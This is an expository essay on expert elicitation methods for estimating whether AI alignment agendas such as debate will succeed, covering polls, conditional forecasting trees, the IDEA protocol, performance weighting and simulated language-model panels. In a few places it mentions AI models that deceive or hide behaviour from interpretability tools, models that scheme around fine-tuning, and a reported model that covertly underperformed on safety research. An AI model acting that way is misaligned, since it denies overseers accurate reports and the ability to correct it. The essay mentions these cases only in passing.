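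Carlsmith's standard is weaker than some others. It doesn't require methods that keep working up to the most powerful AI possible, methods that let a careful developer keep up with a reckless one, or lasting safety. He allows that one developer might solve the problem in his sense shortly before somebody else's rogue AI takes over. An expert who thinks a solution must be permanent should give a solution a much lower probability than Carlsmith would, even if they both expect the same future.

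Any judge would find it hard to apply the part of Carlsmith's definition that measures how well people can draw out an AI's abilities against what the AI would do if it were trying its best. Nobody can observe that best effort directly, because a model that holds back can look just like one that can't do the task. The organisers would need a stand-in, such as a comparable system's performance on the same work.

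### How far wording can move an answer

In mid-2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers (15 according to one announcement) on 14 statements about alignment. It then polled readers of an online forum on the same statements and one more. Respondents marked their agreement on an 11-point scale. CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* invited them to spend less than five minutes on the whole set.

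The statement closest to an agenda was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of the forum voters agreed. The researchers averaged only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Their comments suggest one reason for the spread. One thought it would happen only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave a model a lot of influence over training, such as that of its successor. Another said it depended a lot on specifics. Two researchers could answer several points apart because one pictured a careful developer and the other a careless one, even if they agreed about what would happen in each case.

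Something similar probably happened with the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, which divided forum voters more than any other. CaML suspects that people who agreed were comparing the attention this suffering gets with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed were comparing it with what most of the public thinks, so both groups could be right.

One reader, Vasco, commented under CaML's post that he would like to take part but did not know how to answer. Depending on the definition, he could see the world as already "post-AGI" (after artificial general intelligence) or as never getting there. For the statement that benchmarks will become useless, he wanted to know which benchmarks, by when, and how useless. He wrote that these details mattered because "my answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on definitions". He advised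 clarifying each question until Metaculus could publish it. Another reader reported changing an answer quite a lot after learning from a comment what CaML had meant.

CaML did define some terms in footnotes. It called a benchmark "useless" if its results no longer count as evidence of how models behave outside tests. This roughly settles how useless a benchmark has to be, but not how many benchmarks have to become useless. CaML answered the criticism by saying that more precise questions might be less accessible. That is a reasonable excuse for a forum poll meant to start a discussion, but not for an elicitation that will guide millions of dollars, where the organisers can give the experts hours instead of minutes. CaML's panel was also an odd sample of alignment researchers, since by one reader's count about half of them worked mainly on animals, digital minds or the risk of extreme suffering.

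In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) was building a computer model of the debate over catastrophic risk from AI, made up of hypotheses, cruxes and the links between them. Its members wanted outside experts to correct the model, but before asking them for any numbers, they saw that experts might mean different things by its terms. One example was the question of whether "mesa-optimizers" will emerge. These are, roughly, trained systems that run their own search for ways to reach some goal. Researchers dispute the definition, and people who aren't already worried about mesa-optimizers may not be able to answer at all, so most replies would come from people who are.

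MTAIR's remedy was a card-sorting exercise borrowed from anthropology. An interviewer gives an expert cards with terms from AI safety and asks them to sort the cards into groups that make sense. The expert talks while sorting, can add missing terms, and can copy a card that belongs in two places. The interviewer asks why certain cards went together and whether colleagues would agree. The team had tried this only among themselves and had not worked out how to present the results except in long descriptions. The exercise is still an easy way to find out, before anyone writes a question about debate, whether half the panel thinks "debate" includes a single model criticising its own answers.

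### Breaking the question into steps

Once the meanings are separate, an organiser can ask for them one at a time. Here is an invented example. An expert on debate gives these probabilities:

- researchers reach the technical goal: 0.7
- the method works on the most capable systems, if they reach the goal: 0.5
- developers adopt it, if it works on those systems: 0.6
- it lowers the chance of catastrophe noticeably, if developers adopt it: 0.5

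Each probability after the first takes for granted that all the earlier steps happened. Multiplying them gives the chance that all four happen:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.105.

The organiser then asks the same expert directly how likely the work on debate is to noticeably lower the chance of catastrophe, and the expert says 0.25. Which figure should go into the pool?

The direct answer could be too high, because people easily replace a hard question with an easier one, such as how exciting the research seems, and forget that developers have to adopt a method before it can help. But 0.105 could be too low. If the expert gave the chance of adoption in general instead of the chance given that the method works, the third number is probably too small. Errors in the same direction also compound. If all four numbers should have been 0.1 higher, the product would be about 0.20, nearly double.

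The product also leaves out every other route to success. Perhaps nobody proves the theorem but debate works anyway, or developers never use debate but take a training trick from it that helps. The first three steps all happen with probability 0.21, so at least one of them fails with probability 0.79. If q is the chance that the work lowers the risk even so, then

total = 0.105 + 0.79 × q.

For the total to be 0.25, q, the chance of success by some other route, has to be about 0.18. The organiser learns more by asking the expert whether that sounds right than by averaging the two figures. An expert who thinks q is closer to 0.05 should lower the total to about 0.14, while one who can name three plausible alternative routes might keep 0.25.

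The same arithmetic applies to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The argument starts from a top claim, splits it into smaller claims, and supports those with evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a small part of one, an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. This part has only seven components that need a probability. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a reader would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

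That calculation treats the components as independent, but they often aren't, since several may depend on the same staff and budget. Barrett and colleagues also use a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. If the seven doubts are 0.7% each, the total doubt is at most 4.9%. They list independence as an assumption of this method too, but the bound holds without it. Under both methods, a thorough argument with more claims comes out less certain than a short one that skips over the same difficulties. An organiser comparing several agendas should therefore use the same steps for all of them, or the agenda with the most carefully written plan will look the worst.

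Barrett and colleagues are more helpful on what to ask about each claim. They have critics list the claim's "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt it, and a Delphi panel estimates how likely each defeater is to hold up. All three kinds of defeater would apply to an agenda. Take the claim that debate helps human judges reach true answers. A critic could rebut it with an experiment in which the better liar kept winning. A critic could also undermine the evidence by pointing out that the judges had only easy questions. Or a critic could accept the evidence but reject the inference, because results with today's debaters may not carry over to debaters much smarter than the judge.

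The panel in Barrett and colleagues' trial consisted of 50 copies of a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4o mini, playing 40 expert roles such as economist or policy analyst. They answered in up to five rounds, with a summary of the answers after each. The panel gave 67% to the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and 19% to the one that models scheme and get round fine-tuning. The other six defeaters got between 62% and 73%. When the process was run ten times, the results typically varied by four to seven percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. The pooling rule also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, even though an expert can be consistent without knowing much.

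Barrett and colleagues first tried the method on 100 settled Metaculus questions, where it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Those questions had clear rules for what counted as a yes, but several of the defeaters do not. For example, they report a probability of 69% for "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed". Read literally, that statement is almost certainly true, because it requires only that this be possible. A panel can only forecast a more specific outcome, such as whether, within two years of a system's release, investigators will find an attack that caused more than $10 million in damage and that its victims had hidden for at least six months.

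### Finding questions worth asking

It is easy to write a question that anyone could settle but whose answer would not help a funder. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Short-run questions resolve quickly but their importance is debatable, while questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. The paper recommends asking a mix of the two, and proposes looking for early-warning signs that are strongly related to the long-run outcome but not to one another.

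McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of finding such signs in *Conditional Trees*. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer asked for a probability of extinction, then for events by 2030 or so that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewer repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, to produce a tree of possible events. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would get $1,000.

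A separate team turned the events into 75 forecasting questions. They tried several wordings for each and looked for ways the answer could be yes or no for the wrong reason. Eight superforecasters then gave quick estimates, about a minute per question, to find candidates for a longer survey, where they spent around 20 minutes on each question. There they estimated how likely a yes was and how likely extinction would be after a yes.

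From these answers McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects to move on learning the answer. Write p for the current probability of the ultimate event, c for the chance of a yes, and q₁ and q₀ for the probabilities of the ultimate event after a yes and after a no. Then

value = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

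D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Somebody who is already almost certain has little left to learn, so they divide the value by the most that anybody with that p could gain, which is the gain from learning the ultimate answer itself:

maximum = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p).

The invented expert on debate can serve as an example, with success as the ultimate event and p = 0.25. Suppose a question about a training run next year has a 40% chance of a yes. A yes would take the expert to 0.40 and a no to 0.15. (The two have to average out at the starting point, and they do: 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25.) With logarithms to base 2, D is 0.078 after a yes and 0.043 after a no, so

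value = 0.4 × 0.078 + 0.6 × 0.043 = 0.057.

The maximum is 0.811, so the question scores 7.0%. A question about a more dramatic event, which would raise the expert's probability from 0.25 to 0.90 but has only a 2% chance of happening, scores 3.5%, half as much. Interviewees tended to suggest events of this sort, and McCaslin and colleagues think their interview technique may have encouraged this.

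For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Manifold and Metaculus. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The ninefold ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the interview questions in the comparison had already been filtered for high value, while the others were chosen for their popularity on sites whose users weren't looking for informative questions. One superforecaster also had a large effect on the result. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. It averaged 3.55%, mostly because this superforecaster thought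 it very unlikely but would have raised their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. Without that question, the published averages still give a ratio of about seven, so the advantage seems real for this group, though the group was tiny.

The only alignment question among the ten popular ones was whether OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. This question, which McCaslin and colleagues label "Superalignment success", scored 0.28%, the highest of the ten, against 6.34% for the top question overall. The top question, which resolves in 2050, is whether an AI system will unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts will then find that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger. Solving alignment could still matter a lot despite its question's low score, because the raters put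 the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.25% on average, so good news could not reassure them much. The question was also about an announcement, and a company can announce a solution that doesn't work.

Eleven specialists who were more worried about AI rated random subsets of the questions, and their ratings looked very different. Six of them rated a question on whether there would still be no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070, giving it an average of 14.71%, while the superforecasters gave it 0.37%. But the specialists' ratings averaged 0.63% for the 2030 questions, against 5.9% for questions resolving later. They expected to learn little from anything that would be settled soon, which is discouraging for an organiser who wants useful questions for a funding decision next year.

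The aligned-AGI question also shows how a conditional forecast can mislead. On average, the superforecasters thought extinction slightly less likely if no aligned system existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this condition as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. A better wording would have asked what happens if AGI exists and none of it is aligned. The specialists thought extinction more than twice as likely after a serious warning incident as without one. An incident might show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't see why the specialists were so sure which effect would be larger. The interviewers had not asked them to separate what an incident would reveal about the risk from how it would change the risk, and a funder choosing between agendas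 needs to know what would change it.

These 2024 results can't be properly tested until 2030, when the first questions resolve and we can check whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would. There are already signs of instability. The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in mid-2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up in early 2024, mostly because two people had raised theirs about fourfold. The Superalignment question is also out of date because OpenAI disbanded the team. Later efforts by Barrett and colleagues and by CaML asked experts about specific doubts and statements, but neither measured how much an answer would change anyone's view of an agenda.

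The full procedure is also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues now suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. For a single agenda, half a dozen interviews with supporters and critics might be enough.

### A question sheet for debate

The question sheet below is an invented example, which experts would answer in January 2027. "Debate" covers any method with at least two opposing AI debaters, whoever works on it and whatever they call it, so the work can count as continuing even if a team closes.

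| Question | Date | Conditions | Evidence that counts as yes | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have researchers met the technical goal? | 31 December 2029 | None | A proof that a debate training method keeps the judge's error rate below a stated limit, and a training run that stays below it | Two learning theorists who have never worked on debate, and a third if they disagree |
| Does debate work on the most capable systems? | 31 December 2031 | Answer twice: if researchers met the technical goal, and if they didn't | With one of the three most capable models, judges are right at least 10 percentage points more often when they watch a debate than when they question the model alone | A testing team that the organisers hire in advance |
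| Have developers adopted it? | 31 December 2032 | Answer twice: if debate passed the test on capable systems, and if it failed | Two of the three developers with the most capable models use debate to train or supervise a model they have released | An auditor with access to the developers' records |
| Will people lose control to AI, in Carlsmith's sense? | 31 December 2050 | Answer twice: if funding for debate continues, and if it ends now and the researchers move to their next-best projects | None that could show the effect of the funding | Nobody; the organisers publish both answers unscored |

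Asking experts for the chance of success both if the technical goal is met and if it isn't includes the routes to success that a single chain leaves out. Suppose an expert gives a 0.7 chance that researchers meet the goal, a 0.5 chance that debate works on capable systems if they do, and a 0.2 chance that it works if they don't. The overall chance that debate works is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41, whereas the single chain would have given 0.35. When the date comes, the organisers score the forecast whose condition turned out to be true and cancel the other.

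The test on capable systems needs the most care. If both debaters are honest and the questions are easy, debate could pass without showing anything about deception. So the organisers should require questions whose answers the judges can't look up, and one debater trained to win with a false answer. They should also set aside money to run the test in 2027. Otherwise it may never be run, and the forecast would not resolve.

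Before sending the sheet out, the organisers can write ten imaginary news reports from 2031 and give them to two of the judges separately. One might describe a debate system that raises accuracy by 12 points in physics and lowers it by 3 in law. If one judge answers yes and the other answers no, the wording needs more work.

Karger and colleagues' "reciprocal scoring" could partly substitute for an outcome on the question about losing control. Organisers put forecasters with good records into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams find out within days how close they were. Like the AE Studio respondents who predicted their colleagues' rankings, they are predicting other people's answers, so a good score wouldn't show that anyone is right about debate. The organisers should therefore report it separately.

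## How would a panel be recruited and run?

An organiser could email the question sheet for debate to a dozen researchers and average their replies after a week. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion, after which the researchers answer every question again. Australian researchers began developing the protocol when their government wanted better judgments about biosecurity, and later tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives instructions that a newcomer could follow.

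### Two rounds with a discussion in between

Preparation takes two weeks to four months, depending mostly on how clear the questions already are. The two rounds then take another two to six weeks, for at most 20 to 30 questions. A coordinator, a facilitator and an analyst do the work for a "problem owner", who for an alignment agenda would usually be the funder.

The experts first meet, normally by teleconference, to hear what the study is for and to query the wording of its questions. They may then consult anyone else and read anything, but they mustn't talk to one another about the study until the discussion. This restriction could be awkward because many of them share offices, but it only has to last a few weeks.

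Each expert then investigates the questions alone and privately submits estimates with reasons. Hemming and colleagues advise holding back most background data until this round is over, because people anchor on numbers they see. The analyst checks the answers for mistakes, such as a proportion typed in place of a percentage, and sends everyone a graph of each person's estimate under a codename.

In the discussion, the facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure so high or so low. The panelists don't have to agree. The purpose is to find out where they have read a question differently and to share evidence that only some of them have.

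A trial on Australia's Great Barrier Reef shows how much this can matter. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked volunteers to predict 14 measurements that monitoring agencies were about to make. One was the number of coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish that surveyors would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef. In one group, everyone but one person expected 0.5 or fewer, and that person's much higher answer raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, close to the 0.14 that the surveyors counted.

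Taking the median would also have limited the effect of that outlier, but it wouldn't have shown whether the person who gave it had made a mistake or knew something the others didn't. One participant in the trial entered 60 and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. On a panel about debate, an outlier might come from someone who assumed the judge was another AI model while everyone else assumed it was a person.

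The experts then give their second estimates, again in private, so nobody has to back down in public. The analyst usually averages these with equal weights, but could weight them by performance if the panel has answered seed questions. The published results include every expert's second estimate as well as the average. Estimates from people who drop out after the first round are excluded. In the reef trial, including dropouts' first answers would have made the groups slightly less accurate.

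Of the 44 people in that trial who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' averages improved less, because usually only one or two members of a group changed their answer to any one question.

### A question in four parts

When the answer is a quantity, each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two. They give the extremes first so that they think about what could produce them before settling on a best guess. Confidence has to be between 50% and 100%, since few people would offer a range they thought was probably wrong.

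For the probability of a single event, such as developers adopting debate by 2032, the experts leave out the fourth number, their confidence, because most people can't say what it would mean to be 70% confident in a 30% probability.

Here is an invented example of the four-part version. In June 2027, a testing team will have human judges answer 200 hard questions after questioning one copy of an AI model, and 200 similar questions after watching two copies debate. How many more will the judges get right with the debates? A negative number means they got fewer right with the debates.

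| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Range rescaled to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 28 | 10 | 60% | −6 to 34 |
| B | −12 | 15 | 6 | 90% | −10 to 14 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 4 to 36 |
| Average | | | 12 | | −4 to 28 |

The first three columns of numbers can't be compared as they stand, because C's range is a coin flip and B's is nearly a sure thing. So the analyst stretches or shrinks every range to a common level of confidence, usually 80% or 90%. With L for the lowest value, U for the highest, B for the best guess, C for the stated confidence and S for the common level,

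new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Expert A's lower limit was 12 below the best guess at 60% confidence. At 80% it is 12 × 80/60 = 16 below, which gives −6.

This rule is simple but crude. If expert C's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the 80% range would run from 1 to 39, wider than the 4 to 36 in the table. Hemming and colleagues defend the rule as good enough for comparing answers during the discussion. They tell experts to change their limits in the second round if the rescaled ones look wrong, which only helps if the experts check them.

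Experts choose their own confidence level, which is then converted, because people are bad at producing a range for a level set for them, as O'Hagan found with his taxi question. The four-part question lets people give the range that comes naturally and then judge how confident they are in it. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a test of the format in which ranges rescaled to 80% contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in previous studies.

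Averaging the limits can also hide disagreement. The bottom row of the table looks like the view of one moderately hopeful person, even though C's best guess lies outside B's range. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge evidence that averaging limits performs worse than fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and averaging the distributions.

### IDEA panels on AI risk

The protocol's main uses on AI so far concern harm from cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wanted to turn scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, into probabilities of real-world events. They showed experts five of the puzzles in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI model if that puzzle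 was the hardest the model could solve. The experts knew that forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

Twenty people received invitations and eleven accepted. Two of them couldn't come, two left halfway through, and the organisers excluded the answers of two more who had misunderstood the question. This left five people for the harder puzzles. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle: 7.5 to read about it and make an estimate, 5 to discuss it, and 2.5 to revise the estimate.

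The experts thought that the AI models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide mainly because the experts held their discussions in two groups, which settled on different estimates. The organisers had given both groups the same materials and made sure each had a similar mix of employers. On the fourth puzzle, the three people remaining in one group started at 40%, 55% and 60%, and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two in the other group started at 32% and 35%, and both ended at 33%.

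Each group reached a consensus after five minutes of discussion, although IDEA discussions aren't supposed to produce one, and the two groups disagreed with each other. One argued that many criminals have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other argued that real malware operations are messier than the puzzles. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have reported either about 58% or 33%, and the close agreement within the group would have made the estimate seem more reliable than it was. An organiser studying an alignment agenda should therefore run at least two separate discussions and compare the results, even if it means recruiting more people.

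Some participants also felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time. Others asked what defences the victim had and how long the attackers could take, and several had already assumed different answers.

SaferAI, the organisation behind that pilot, published a more ambitious project in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of cyberattack. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of these types, ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine took part.

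SaferAI stopped at one panel because of the experts' workload. The ransomware model had ten uncertain factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage from a successful attack. Each factor needed an estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, limits, a confidence level and reasons. After a discussion led by superforecasters, the experts went through their estimates again. Murray and colleagues say one such model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

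Some of the answers may reflect fatigue after around forty estimates rather than the experts' opinions. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, which would mean that AI hinders attackers. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many attackers there would be, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 100%.

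Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgment. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. An expert who is far from the group and very sure may be overconfident or may be the only one who is right, and nobody can tell which without outcomes. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

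Before the main study, SaferAI asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which it had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This check was tried on only one reviewer, but it would be easy to copy. An organiser could plant a few false claims in a draft briefing on debate to check whether its reviewers are paying attention, then remove the claims before the panel sees it.

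### What 272 experts add

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a much larger Delphi study of 272 experts, including academics, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. They estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk would be over the five years to 2030. If organisations took no new measures against them, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

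Suppose that each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and that they were independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85.

The risks overlap a great deal, so the experts weren't committed to 85%. But a facilitator should read that number out and ask whether anybody believes it. If nobody does, some of the individual estimates are probably too high.

The definition of a catastrophe may account for part of the problem. It covered any of three outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of something intangible such as democratic norms. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert could therefore give fraud a high probability of "catastrophe" while expecting the world in 2030 to look quite normal.

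A panel of 272 isn't necessarily more accurate than a panel of ten. When Hemming and colleagues pooled all 58 people who finished the reef trial, the result was no better than that of an average group of five to nine. Their practical guide recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people, which leaves room for dropouts. A larger panel does offer breadth. MIT could cover topics from privacy to weapons, and a study of that size can compare views across professions. For a single alignment agenda, there may not be 272 people who could give an informed answer, and a funder would learn more from twelve who spent a week on it.

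### Authors, rivals and critics

Choosing the twelve panelists is difficult. The researchers who developed debate know the most about it, but they also have the most to lose from a low estimate, since their grants, their reputations and several years of their work depend on debate. The people most doubtful of debate may have dismissed it early and never read the proofs.

Choosing panel members by reputation may not help much. In the reef trial, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted how accurate they were. The most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among the colleagues nominated as experts. The nominations went to 85 men and 37 women, although the women who took part were better calibrated. Their 80% ranges typically contained the truth 81% of the time, against 61% for the men, partly because the women's ranges were somewhat wider.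 In the second round, six of the eight randomly assembled groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals.

This is good evidence against inviting only famous researchers, but weaker evidence that knowledge of the agenda doesn't matter, because the reef volunteers could look up past temperatures and starfish counts. Panellists can't look up how often debate has worked on an AI system more capable than its judges, so they have to reason from how the method works, which gives an agenda's authors an advantage.

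Hemming and colleagues recommend a varied panel and, for contentious subjects, a balanced and transparent selection process. An organiser might let the researchers who proposed debate nominate three people and its critics another three, then fill the other seats with learning theorists and psychologists who study human judgment. Everyone would need the same short briefing on how debate works, written by one of its proposers and checked by a critic. This departs somewhat from the advice to withhold background material, but facts about a method anchor people less than forecasts do, and a critic who doesn't understand the method can't give useful estimates.

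Including both insiders and outsiders doesn't remove the problem, because the panel's average still depends on how many of each there are. Suppose an agenda's authors and their collaborators average 60% and everyone else averages 25%. With four insiders and eight outsiders, the panel's average is 37%. With eight insiders and four outsiders, it is 48%, even though each group's average is unchanged.

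Declarations of interest help readers see this. They should cover employers, grants, shares in AI companies and strong public positions, and they should apply to outsiders too. A researcher on a rival agenda has a reason to rate debate low because the two compete for the same money. Some overlap is almost unavoidable in a small field. The malware pilot lists one of its own five authors among its participants. But a funder can't work out from a declaration how far to adjust anyone's estimate.

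The better remedy is to report insiders' and outsiders' estimates separately, next to the pooled figure. This takes almost no extra work and discards no information. If insiders give an agenda a 60% chance of success and outsiders give it 25%, the insiders may know more or may be too optimistic. To investigate, the organiser can ask everyone about several agendas. If debate researchers are more hopeful than others about debate but not about interpretability, their optimism is specific to their own work. They may still know more about debate, so the next step is to check whether they also predict the results of debate experiments better than outsiders do.

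Reporting insiders' answers separately makes it harder to protect their identities. If only three insiders take part, colleagues may recognise them from their reasoning, even under codenames. In that case, the organisers could publish only the insiders' average.

A stricter option is to treat the authors as witnesses, who present their evidence and answer questions between the rounds but make no estimates. This avoids the objection that the authors judged their own work. However, it loses the forecasts of the people who know the most, and a persuasive author can still influence everyone else's second estimates. For a funding decision, it seems better to collect the authors' estimates and keep them separate from the others. In either case, nobody who stands to receive the money should be the facilitator.

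### Can language models fill the seats?

A panel of language models can redo all 50 estimates in an afternoon without fatigue. SaferAI used one for the attack types that its human experts didn't cover. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, five detailed personas, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them, and averaged their answers. It ran only one round because a second hadn't significantly changed the quality of the estimates. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

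On the ransomware model, where SaferAI could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When all the factors were combined, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and they sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one.

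Lorenz and Fritz built a fuller imitation of a Delphi study in *Scalable Delphi*. A language model plays five personas in place of the experts, and another copy of the model acts as mediator. To test accuracy, they showed a panel AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks and asked it to estimate one score they had left out. This test used a single round without the mediator. The estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores for the two strongest models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores.

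Those results are strong, but the task was only to fill a gap in a table of similar numbers. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation disappeared or turned negative, so the panels were relying on knowledge of how good particular models are. They were worse at judging their own uncertainty, and their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. An organiser would have to test such a panel on the outcomes of alignment research, which are less regular than benchmark scores, before asking it about debate.

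Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware pilot. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed by nearly 17. Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates. In contrast, the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts tended to be closer to those of the more cautious humans. A simulated panel can evidently resemble human experts, but which ones depends on the model and the prompts.

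Changing the persona adds less variety than changing the model. In the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models barely changed. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five experts. An organiser can get more variety by using models from several developers and looking at their first-round answers.

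Models can also have something like a conflict of interest. Their developers have their own alignment agendas, and a model may have picked up its developer's optimism in training. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. An organiser should treat a model like any other insider and report its estimates separately from the human panel's.

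Simulated panels are more clearly useful for testing the questions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, both of their panels gave strangely low figures for the size of a ransom. The models' reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied two figures from the question sheet, the share of victims who pay and the average amount they pay, when the question was only about the amount. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could run the debate questions past several models and fix the wording before any human expert answers them.

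## How does performance weighting turn test answers into influence?

Once the panel on debate has submitted its second estimates, the analyst combines the twelve experts' answers into one set. Equal weighting gives each expert a twelfth of the influence. Cooke's classical model sets each expert's share from two scores on the seed questions, one for calibration and one for how narrow the expert's ranges are. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the arithmetic in detail.

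### Counting where the truth falls

For every question, each expert gives three numbers, known as quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. The IDEA protocol lets experts choose their own level of confidence, but here the levels are fixed. Everyone's answers therefore divide the possible values into four bins with the same expected shares,

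p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N seed questions, the analyst counts how many true answers fell into each of an expert's bins and divides by N to get the observed shares, s. The gap between s and p is

I(s, p) = Σ s × ln(s/p),

summed over the four bins. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which McCaslin and colleagues used to value forecasting questions.) Then

calibration score = probability that χ² exceeds 2N × I(s, p),

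where χ² is a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom. If an expert is perfectly calibrated and N is large, 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows that distribution. The score is therefore the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It isn't the probability that the expert is well calibrated.

Here is an invented example with ten seed questions, each asking what percentage of answers human judges got right in some experiment. The true answers are 25, 42, 44, 46, 49, 51, 51.5, 54, 57 and 75. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three numbers every time. Expert A always says 30, 50 and 70, so the truths fall (1, 4, 4, 1) across A's bins, and

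I(s, p) = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044.

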